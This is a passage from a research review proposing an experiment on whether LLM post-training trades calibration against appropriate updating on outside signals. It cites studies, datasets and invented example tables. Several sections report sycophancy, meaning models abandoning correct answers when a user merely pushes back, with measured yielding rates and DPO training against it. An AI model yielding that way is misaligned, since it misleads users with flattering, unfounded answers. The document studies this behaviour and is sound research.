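RLCR shows that training can improve a model's own calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, but these experiments don't test how it affects responsiveness to outside signals. Damani and colleagues came closest in the training data, where they took two thirds of the questions and removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. A model could get a higher reward by lowering its confidence when evidence was missing, so it had a reason to adjust to the contents of the prompt. But the main comparisons don't measure how far confidence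 moves when a verdict is added to a finished answer.

### Updating on scientific evidence

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, October 2026) measured updating directly. Models received a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug raises the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell. They then saw up to 16 results from related experiments and stated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The hypotheses came from three fields (drug effects on genes, gene knockouts and genetic associations), and half were true.

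The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open post-trained model, and called them Ibis0. They trained two with reinforcement learning, using the Brier-based reward $1-(p-\theta)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $\theta$ is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if not. One answered immediately and the other reasoned first. The third was a classifier trained with the logarithmic loss, which output a single number instead of text.

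To check the size of the updates, Igoe and colleagues compared each change in a model's log-odds with the change in how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. The slope is 1 if updates are the right size and below 1 if the model overreacts. The earlier regression runs in the opposite direction, so a signal slope above 1 means overreaction there. They also tested whether a supporting and an opposing result together moved the model by the sum of their separate effects. They measured the mismatch in decibans (dB), a scale on which an increase of 10 dB multiplies the odds by ten.

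| Model | Calibration error | AUROC | Update slope | Mismatch for combined evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, answering immediately | 0.310 | 0.661 | 0.13 | 7.54 dB |
| Ibis0, answering immediately | 0.032 | 0.773 | 0.89 | Below 1 dB |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.033 | 0.733 | Between 0.41 and 0.89 | Below 1 dB |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.066 | 0.820 | 0.41 | 4.16 dB |

Calibration error here is a smoothed measure similar to ECE that doesn't use bins. Before training, the model's updates were about eight times too large. After training with the Brier reward, the version that answers immediately made updates only about 12% too large, and its calibration error was a tenth of its earlier value. This is the best evidence that one training run can improve both calibration and updating.

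Much of the improvement might have come simply from smaller updates. Making all of Qwen3's updates about seven times smaller would by itself have raised the slope from 0.13 to 0.89 and reduced the mismatch from 7.54 to 1.1 dB, close to what Igoe and colleagues found. Less extreme probabilities can therefore correct overconfidence and overreaction together. But training also made the model give more weight to relevant results, which shrinking every update by the same factor wouldn't do. On drug effects, the correlation between an update's size and the result's relevance, as ranked by experts, rose from 0.07 to 0.22.

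The classifier also gave extra weight to early results. Its bias of 1.01 dB was the largest among the three trained versions. Letting a model reason reduced this bias by about 0.5 dB, both before and after training.

A model can update consistently but by the wrong amount. A model that ignores all evidence passes both consistency tests, since neither the order nor the combination of results affects it. So does a model that counts every result twice, although it would move from 50% to 94% on evidence that justifies 80%. Good forecasts don't guarantee good updates either. The classifier had the highest AUROC and the best Brier score, but its updates were more than twice as large as they should have been.

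Two features of the study limit what it shows about the trade-off. The calibration errors in the table come from prompts that already contained 2 to 16 results, so they don't measure intrinsic calibration. The slope also leaves out every step where the stated probability didn't change, which was 68% of steps for the Ibis0 version that answers immediately. Many of the results at those steps were probably uninformative, but if the model ignored some useful ones, the slope wouldn't reflect that underreaction.

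The skill also transferred only partly. When Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of its gain in calibration but essentially none of its gain in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Even the calibration gain may have transferred only because half of the hypotheses in every field were true.

### Resisting pressure without ignoring evidence

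The nearest evidence for a real trade-off comes from training against sycophancy, a problem that ordinary post-training often leaves in place. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four post-trained models on trivia, common misconceptions, fact checking and algebra. They used four conditions:

- a baseline, in which the model answers without feedback
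- pressure, in which the user says "I think the answer is...", names a wrong answer and asks, "Are you sure?"
- evidence, in which the user supplies a reference note that supports the right answer
- user evidence, in which the user presents the same note as a personal opinion

Unsupported yielding is the share of right answers that a model abandons under pressure. Rational updating is the share of wrong answers that it corrects after seeing evidence. The table gives the averages over the four datasets before any further training.

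| Model | Unsupported yielding | Rational updating, reference note | Rational updating, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Llama-3.2-3B, which hardly responded to Cataneo's hints in conversation, gave up almost three quarters of its right answers when a user merely suggested a wrong one. Its weak response to the hints therefore wasn't due to a general resistance to outside input.

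Ma and colleagues then used DPO to train each model to keep right answers under pressure. This reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 it also reduced at least one of the two updating rates. Qwen3 yielded more often after the training on all four datasets. Training the models only to accept evidence worked in 13 combinations, but in 7 of those it also increased yielding. On algebra, for example, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's updating by 15.0 percentage points and its yielding by 11.7.

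The proposed fix was to train on both kinds of examples together. For Llama-3.1-8B, this undid most of the damage. The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points, with the two updating rates written as reference note / user's opinion.

| Dataset | Pressure training, yielding | Pressure training, updating | Combined training, yielding | Combined training, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
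| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 / −3.0 | −20.8 | +11.9 / +11.9 |
| PopQA (trivia) | −41.9 | +9.6 / +11.3 | −46.9 | +13.5 / +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER (fact checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 / −48.9 | −26.4 | +0.9 / +9.7 |
| AQuA (algebra) | −25.9 | −18.3 / −53.2 | +11.1 | +7.3 / −0.2 |

The training examples probably explain the losses. In the examples about pressure, the model's first answer is always right, so the model can do perfectly by never changing it. That strategy fails once the data also includes wrong first answers followed by evidence.

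Across all four models, combined training reduced yielding and raised both updating rates in 9 of 16 combinations. Ma and colleagues count the other seven as trade-offs, under a rule that includes any worsening, however small. In one of the seven, Gemma-3-4B yielded 15.4 points less often and corrected more answers after a user's opinion, but its updating on reference notes fell by half a point. Other cases were worse, such as Llama-3.1-8B on algebra, which yielded more often. These results are better evidence that the two goals are hard to achieve together in practice than that they inherently conflict.

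The difficulty also arises with SFT on only the preferred responses. In that setting, pressure training reduced updating in 9 of the 13 combinations where it lowered yielding, and combined training had mixed effects in 6 of 16. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice between DPO and SFT.

The study also doesn't measure calibration, because it records changes in the model's answers but not its confidence in them. The evidence given to the model always supports the right answer, so a model that would trust any reference note, even a false one, could do well.

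To find out why the two behaviours are hard to separate, Ma and colleagues looked for the neurons that contributed most to each. Between 38% and 90% of the top 50 were shared, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance. The average changes in the models' internal states also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.40 to 0.84 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Some of this similarity is unsurprising, since both behaviours involve changing an answer. The researchers also measured both against a prompt with no second message, so any follow-up message might produce part of the same change.

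They also tried to separate the behaviours without training, by adding these directions to a model's internal states as it answered. In one version, they first removed the part that each direction shared with the other. With this step, 10 of 36 settings raised both updating rates without increasing yielding, compared with 5 without it. The gains were small, and they tested the method only on TruthfulQA, with 120 test questions. For Llama-3.2-3B, the best setting raised each updating rate by 1.3 percentage points, or one more corrected answer out of 75.

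## An experiment that would test the trade-off

Researchers could test for a trade-off with public models and a moderate amount of training. They would need to measure how well calibrated each model is without an outside signal, and how closely its updates match an ideal observer's when it gets one. Li and colleagues point out that models making the same prediction now can still weight the next piece of evidence differently.

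### What counts as a trade-off

Calibration can improve and appropriate updating worsen in the same stage of training, but this is a trade-off only if improving one further worsens the other. Suppose a stage improves calibration because its examples express accurate confidence, and worsens updating because none of them contains an outside signal. Adding outside signals to the examples might then repair the updating without worsening calibration.

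Let $C(m)$ be the calibration error of model $m$ without a signal, and let $U(m)$ be its updating error, which is zero if it responds to signals as an ideal observer would. Among models trained from the same starting point,

$$U^*(c) = \min\{\,U(m) : C(m) \le c\,\}$$

is the best updating that any model achieves with a calibration error of at most $c$. There is a trade-off if $U^*$ rises substantially as $c$ falls. A small rise proves little, because a stricter limit on $c$ only removes models from the comparison, so the minimum can rise by chance but can never fall. Researchers should therefore decide how large a rise counts before they see any results.

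One model that is close to the best on both calibration and responsiveness to outside signals would refute the claim that the trade-off is inherent. The narrower claim, that training on ordinary preference data causes the trade-off, could still be true if a different kind of data avoided it, so the experiment has to test both.

Calibration also has to improve, because a model that becomes worse at updating and no better calibrated does not show a trade-off. Ma and colleagues applied a similar rule to their training against sycophancy, counting a trade-off only where the training had achieved its goal.

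### Parts of the experiment that already exist

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the closest tests of what the preference stage does. It measured how often OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when a user challenged it, using 11 challenges that ranged from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook said otherwise. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, and the later RLVR stage hardly changed it. But in Tülu 3, the official DPO stage slightly lowered the rate.

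Preference training therefore made one model more responsive to unsupported challenges and another slightly less responsive. Neither result shows how the models respond to valid corrections, because the test used only questions that every model had answered correctly. Blank and colleagues also didn't measure calibration.

Other studies cover different parts of the experiment:

| Study | Compares training stages | States how reliable the signal is | Measures calibration without a signal | Trains several versions from one checkpoint |
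|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laubrock | Yes, but tested base rates only in base and final models | Gives a base rate, which didn't match the texts | Not in the main analysis | Yes, with SFT |
| Kumaran and colleagues | No | Yes, but the advice wasn't right at that rate | Yes | No |
| *The Alignment Paradox* | Yes | No signals | Yes | Yes, with two forms of DPO |
| Blank and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes, with DPO and SFT |
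| Ma and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, with DPO and SFT |
| Xie and colleagues | No | No signals | Yes | Yes, with SFT, DPO and GRPO |

No study in the table meets all four requirements.

### Part one: existing checkpoints

The first part of the experiment compares public checkpoints from before and after each training stage. Laubrock lists such checkpoints for three base models. OLMo 2 7B has checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. OLMo 3 7B has checkpoints after the same stages for its Think and Instruct versions, and a third version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Apertus 1.5 8B has checkpoints after SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage.

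*The Alignment Paradox* used two more model lines, Tülu 3 (built on Llama 3.1 8B) and Zephyr (built on Mistral 7B). Tulu 2, which Leng and colleagues tested, adds Llama 2. This makes six base models with public checkpoints from before and after a DPO stage. The model lines aren't fully independent, because OLMo 2 uses the Tülu 3 mixture as its SFT data.

Llama-3.2-3B can't help separate the stages, but researchers should still include its base and Instruct versions to fill the cell missing from Cataneo's table.

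#### The same prompt at every stage

A chat template can greatly change a model's confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* counted wrong answers with a token probability of at least 95% on 22,267 trivia questions. Llama-3-8B gave 18 such answers as a base model and 637 as an Instruct model with its chat template. Removing the template reduced the Instruct model's count to 108, eliminating 85% of the increase. For Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, removing it eliminated 66% and 49% of the increase.

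The paper attributes most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, but these figures support that only for Mistral, and only by a small margin. Even the prompts without a template differed slightly, since the base models also saw an instruction and two solved examples.

The main comparison should therefore give every checkpoint the same plain text, including any solved examples. Researchers can then test the post-trained models again with their chat templates and report those results separately.

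Three prompt wordings, fixed in advance and with results averaged across them, would be a reasonable minimum, because the measured effect can depend on the wording. When Laubrock moved the question before the text, the measured effect of post-training on a model's ability to recognize AI texts changed by an average of 0.30 in $d'$, while the average size of the effect was 0.43. Only 8 of 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three of the prompts he tried.

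#### The conditions

Each question has two options. The model first chooses one without a signal, which gives its prior confidence. A second prompt then reports which option a checker chose and how reliable the checker is, and asks how likely it is that the model's first choice is right. The second prompt varies in five ways:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Signal reliability | 50%, 65%, 80%, 95% |
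| Verdict | Supports or opposes the model's answer |
| Source | An automatic checker or the user |
| Request | A casual question about confidence, or an instruction to take the verdict into account |
| Model's first answer | Shown as its own, or hidden |

The experimenters can set every factor except whether the checker's verdict supports or opposes the model's answer. Kumaran and colleagues presented each question once with supporting advice and once with opposing advice, so the advice was right about half the time, regardless of the accuracy given in the prompt. To make a stated accuracy of 80% true, researchers should pick 80% of the questions at random and have the checker choose the right option on those and the wrong option on the rest. Whether the checker agrees with the model then depends on the model's own answer.

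Random selection also makes the checker's mistakes independent of the model's, which the ideal observer assumes, so the prompt should describe the checker as using a separate method. All checkpoints should receive the same verdicts, so that random variation in the verdicts can't cause differences between checkpoints.

The number of opposing verdicts depends on the accuracy of both the model and the checker. If a model answers 75% of 2,000 questions correctly, a checker that is 95% accurate will oppose 550 of its answers, or 27.5% (0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95). A checker that is 50% accurate will oppose 1,000.

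Because the verdict is determined in this way, the other factors give 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 prompts per question. We add two prompts without a signal, one with the answer shown and one with it hidden, to measure how far confidence moves for reasons other than the signal. Eight more, described below, contain an irrelevant number. For 2,000 questions in three wordings, that makes 252,000 prompts per checkpoint for each measure of confidence. This is manageable for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters because each reply is a few tokens long.

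#### Two measures of confidence

Researchers should record both the token probability of the chosen option and the model's stated confidence, and analyse them separately. They should measure the token probability before the model writes any reasoning, because after that the answer token mostly repeats the conclusion the model has already written.

Base models may not answer a casual question with a number, which would leave the most important cell empty. Researchers can instead calculate the probability the model assigns to each percentage on a fixed list, then average the percentages using those probabilities as weights. This always produces a figure, but the figure means little if the model would have written something other than a number.

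Laubrock faced the same problem with one-word answers and excluded conditions in which a model placed less than 30% of its probability on the two permitted words. The same rule would work here, as long as the report lists the excluded cells.

### Controls

The 50% checker's verdict carries no information, so any drop in the model's confidence when this checker disagrees with it measures a general reaction to disagreement. Subtracting this drop from the drop when the 80% checker disagrees shows how much the model used the stated reliability.

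The irrelevant-number prompts replace the verdict with a sentence such as "The checker ran for 80 seconds", using the same four numbers as the reliabilities. A model that copies numbers would report about 80% confidence after this sentence. It would also report about 80% after a checker that is 80% reliable disagrees with its answer, when its confidence should fall. Together, these two conditions distinguish copying from updating, which a hint that states a confidence figure can't do.

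#### Questions matched on accuracy

Accuracy can change so much between training stages that it largely determines the calibration error. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports that Tülu 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K was 32% for the base model, 66% after SFT and 82% after DPO. On MMLU, it was 42%, 60% and 64%.

Such results are hard to interpret if the accuracies are uncertain, as *The Alignment Paradox* shows. It reports that ECE rose after post-training in all five of its model pairs, for example from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama-3.1-8B. In its main table, that model's accuracy on the two trivia sets combined fell from 55% to 46%, but in a table that lists the sets separately, accuracy rose on both, from 32% to 43% and from 49% to 62%. Calibration worsened in both tables, and lower accuracy could explain part of this only if the main table is correct.

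Researchers can match two checkpoints' accuracy exactly by keeping only the questions that both answer correctly or both answer incorrectly. Suppose that, of 2,000 questions, both checkpoints get 1,000 right and 400 wrong. Only the later checkpoint gets another 450 right, and only the earlier one gets the remaining 150 right. On the full set, accuracy rises from 57.5% at the earlier checkpoint to 72.5% at the later one. On the 1,400 matched questions, both have an accuracy of 71.4%, so any difference in calibration error must come from their confidence.

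Dies and colleagues matched beliefs in a similar way. But matched questions tend to be clearly easy or clearly hard, which can make confidence look better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The results for all questions should therefore appear alongside those for the matched questions.

#### A temperature for each checkpoint

Post-training that only sharpens a model's probabilities would also make its response to signals look larger. To remove this effect, researchers can fit one temperature per checkpoint on separate questions without signals, then divide the log-odds from before and after the signal by that temperature. They should use these adjusted log-odds to compute the updating error, but use the original confidence for the calibration error, since adjusting it would erase the difference the experiment is meant to measure.

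Users see the unadjusted number, however, so a model that weighs a signal correctly but reports confidence on a distorted scale can still mislead them. The report should therefore also include the unadjusted responses.

### Part two: training from one checkpoint

Comparing checkpoints can show when a change occurred, but each training stage differs from the one before it in data, method and amount of training at once. The second part starts every run from the same SFT checkpoint and varies these three factors separately. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows that this is practical with a small model by rerunning the whole post-training of OLMo 2 1B with the Allen Institute's public scripts.

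Five kinds of training would separate the main explanations:

| Training | Data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Standard preference pairs | Tests the original claim |
| Balanced DPO | Pairs in which the preferred response is the more assertive one exactly half the time | Removes the reward for sounding sure |
| DPO with signals | Standard pairs plus conversations with truthful checkers | Tests whether a model can achieve both goals |
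| Further SFT | Only the preferred responses from the standard pairs | Measures the effect of more training without comparisons |
| Shuffled DPO | Standard pairs with the preferred response picked at random | Measures the effect of DPO updates without a consistent preference |

The experiment needs further SFT because extra training of any kind can change calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* found that calibration could shift considerably after one epoch (a single pass through the data) and differed between runs with different random seeds.

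The shuffled version follows *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which used one as a placebo when training models against sycophancy. Such a placebo may have its own effects. In Laubrock's training study, random labels slightly worsened the model's judgments of chat messages, and its tendency to answer "human" or "AI" varied widely between seeds. He also included an unrelated yes-or-no task, which kept performance close to that of a model trained without any added judgments.

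#### Choosing the preference pairs

In the conversations with checkers, the preferred response should state the probability that an ideal observer would reach. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) supports this choice. In a flight recommendation task, SFT on the outputs of an optimal Bayesian model made a language model's behaviour nearly Bayesian, while SFT on the true answers did not. It is unknown whether training on preference pairs would have the same effect.

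The checkers in training should differ from those in the test. For example, training could use reliabilities of 65% and 95%, and the test could use 50% and 80% with new wordings. A model that has only memorized suitable replies should then do worse on the test. The training conversations also teach the model to state accurate probabilities, so this training can show that a model can meet both goals, but not which part of the data made that possible.

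Researchers also need to control which models write the responses. In OLMo 3's preference data, Qwen3-32B wrote many of the preferred responses and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. When Blank and colleagues trained only on such pairs, the model gave in to 35% of challenges, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected responses.

Almost none of the pairs showed a user correcting the model, so reading the data wouldn't have revealed the problem. Qwen3-32B gives in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and DPO seems to have passed this difference on to the trained model. All the datasets should therefore use the same models in the same proportions to write the preferred and rejected responses. It would also be sensible to repeat ordinary DPO with a second public dataset, because Tülu 3's official data had a different effect from OLMo 3's.

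The runs must be large enough to produce the effect under study. Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 pairs to reach the level of OLMo 3's official DPO checkpoint. Laubrock's smaller SFT runs, which used 2% of OLMo 2's conversations and updated only a small set of added weights, didn't reproduce the changes caused by the official SFT. If ordinary DPO changes neither calibration nor updating in a small run, that is weak evidence about full-scale training.

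#### Varying the strength of training

Researchers can vary the drift penalty $\beta$ to test whether improving either calibration or responsiveness to outside signals worsens the other. Xie and colleagues used only one value, 0.05. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, they used an empty string as the rejected response, so the pairs taught the model to prefer a right answer to no answer, whereas typical preference data compare two complete responses.

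*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) tried $\beta$ values from 0.1 to 5, using pairs that a model created by judging its own solutions. Accuracy was 5% with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and 14% with the best configuration, which had a $\beta$ of 5. Changing $\beta$ can therefore change accuracy as well as confidence, so this part of the experiment also needs the accuracy-matched questions.

$\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 5 would cover this range. With three seeds for each value and four kinds of DPO, the experiment needs 60 DPO runs, plus further SFT runs of several lengths. Further SFT has no $\beta$, but researchers can compare DPO and SFT runs whose trained models have the same KL divergence from the starting checkpoint.

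Some models may need more seeds than others. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trained four models to be better calibrated, with three seeds each. The standard deviation of the calibration error was at most 0.002 for OLMo 2 7B and Vicuna 7B but larger for Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B.

A plot of calibration error against updating error, with one point per run, would show any trade-off. If there is one, stronger training lowers calibration error but raises updating error, and no kind of training keeps both errors low.

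### Estimates and statistical tests

The experiment allows thousands of comparisons, so researchers should choose two main ones in advance. The first is the change in ECE across the preference stage, without a signal, on questions matched for accuracy. The second is the change in updating error after an automatic checker's verdict, when the model's answer is shown and the question about confidence is worded casually. This condition is closest to Cataneo's conversational test.

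Researchers can calculate the updating error by estimating the signal slope separately for supporting and opposing verdicts, then averaging the two slopes' distances from 1. A slope that falls from 2 to 1 therefore counts as an improvement, even though the model has become less responsive.

The 42 prompts about each question are related, so they aren't 42 independent observations. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole questions, which means repeatedly drawing questions at random with replacement, keeping every prompt and checkpoint for each, and recalculating the estimates. Laubrock resampled whole groups of related texts for the same reason.

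These intervals describe uncertainty about the questions, not about other models. A claim about preference training in general needs the model family as its unit, with one average change per family. For $n$ families with a mean change $\bar d$ and a standard deviation $s_d$, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

With six families, $t$ must exceed 2.57 for a two-sided p-value below 0.05, so the mean change must exceed 2.57/√6, or about 1.05 standard deviations. With five families, it must exceed 1.24. Even with six, a true average change must be about 1.4 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detection. Laubrock's test met this standard, since post-training lowered $d'$ by an average of 0.34 across six families, or about 1.56 standard deviations ($p$ = 0.012).

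We can conclude that better calibration and worse updating occur together only if both tests are significant. A very small p-value in one test can't make up for a weak result in the other.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewarded a model for agreeing with wrong answers and found that its ECE rose by 0.006 (p = 0.38). This result is compatible with either worse calibration or no effect, though the paper describes it as a consistent direction of decline.

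To support a claim of no change, researchers should set the smallest change that matters and check that the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that distance of zero. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* used limits of ±0.05 in AUROC. For this experiment, ±0.02 in ECE and ±0.10 in updating error might be suitable.

### An example with invented data

Suppose researchers give 1,000 two-option questions to an SFT checkpoint and five models trained from it. All six models get the same 800 right, so their accuracy is 80%. A checker with a stated reliability of 80% supports 640 of the right answers and opposes the other 160. It supports 40 of the 200 wrong answers and opposes the other 160.

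An answer is therefore right 94% of the time when the checker supports it (640 of 680) and 50% of the time when the checker opposes it (160 of 320). To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each model is equally confident in all its answers before the verdict, and that its confidence afterwards depends only on the verdict.

| Model | Confidence before | After support | After opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
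| SFT checkpoint | 65% | 77% | 50% |
| Ordinary DPO, β = 1 | 70% | 79% | 57% |
| Ordinary DPO, β = 0.3 | 75% | 81% | 68% |
| Ordinary DPO, β = 0.1 | 80% | 83% | 77% |
| Further SFT | 66% | 77% | 50% |
| DPO with signals, β = 0.1 | 80% | 93% | 52% |

The SFT checkpoint is underconfident. Its accuracy is 0.80 and its confidence is 0.65, so its ECE is 0.15. Its log-odds before the verdict are 0.62 and should be 1.39 to match its accuracy, so the temperature that calibrates it is 0.62/1.39 = 0.45.

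After a supporting verdict, the model's log-odds rise by 0.59 to 1.21. Dividing this change by the temperature gives 1.32. A checker that is right 80% of the time warrants a change of 1.39, so the signal slope is 1.32/1.39 = 0.95. After an opposing verdict, the log-odds fall by 0.62 to zero. Dividing this change by the temperature gives 1.39, so the slope is 1. The average slope is 0.98 and the updating error is 0.02.

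The same steps for the other models give:

| Model | ECE before the verdict | Average signal slope | Updating error | Average gap by verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary DPO, β = 1 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary DPO, β = 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Further SFT | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
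| DPO with signals, β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With ordinary pairs, each reduction in $\beta$ improves calibration and worsens updating, so preference training on them has a trade-off in this example. Further SFT hardly changes either measure, so the trade-off isn't caused by more training in general. The last column, which compares confidence after the verdict with accuracy and uses no temperature, also shows that updating gets worse. The model trained with a $\beta$ of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated without a signal, but after it sees the verdicts, its confidence is less accurate than the SFT checkpoint's.

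DPO with signals reaches the same perfect calibration, and its updating error is 0.08 higher than the SFT checkpoint's. If the researchers had set 0.10 as the smallest increase that matters, they would conclude that the trade-off comes from the ordinary preference data and isn't inherent.

Skipping the temperature adjustment would have hidden part of the effect. The SFT checkpoint's slope would have been 0.44 instead of 0.98, because its log-odds are shrunk towards zero. With a $\beta$ of 1, the slope would have fallen only from 0.44 to 0.38, whereas the adjusted slope falls from 0.98 to 0.62.

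These results come from one base model. Suppose that, in part one, the updating error changes across the DPO stage by +0.60, +0.45, +0.30, +0.20, +0.05 and −0.10 in six families. Updating worsens in five of them, and the mean change across all six is +0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.26 and a p-value of about 0.06. The researchers could say that ordinary DPO caused a trade-off in the model they trained, but not yet that preference training usually worsens updating.

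### What each result would imply

Several of these patterns could occur in the same experiment, for example if SFT causes part of the change and DPO the rest.

| Result | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Stronger ordinary DPO improves calibration and worsens updating, and every other kind of training that improves calibration also worsens updating | A trade-off exists for all the methods tested, although an untested method might avoid it |
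| Ordinary DPO shows the trade-off, but DPO with signals achieves both goals | The ordinary preference data cause the trade-off, and it isn't inherent |
| Ordinary DPO shows the trade-off, but balanced DPO doesn't | A reward for sounding sure is the likely cause |
| Both changes are already present at the SFT checkpoint, and DPO adds little | They co-occur during SFT, and preference training isn't the main cause |
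| Further SFT or shuffled DPO has the same effect as ordinary DPO | The preferences themselves aren't the cause |
| ECE falls on all questions but not on matched ones | Higher accuracy explains the apparent gain in calibration |
| The model uses the checker only when the prompt asks it to | The model can update, and the wording of the question explains most of the effect |
| The base model follows irrelevant numbers as closely as verdicts | Its responsiveness is copying, so post-training removed nothing useful |
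| Responses to signals change before the temperature adjustment but not after it | Post-training changed the scale of the model's confidence, not the relative weight of the signal |
| Token probability responds to the checker but stated confidence doesn't | The problem lies in how the model reports its confidence |
| Calibration and updating improve together | The claimed trade-off is wrong for that stage |
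| Calibration worsens, whatever happens to updating | The claim fails, because calibration didn't improve |
| The confidence intervals include both no change and an important one | The experiment was too small to decide |
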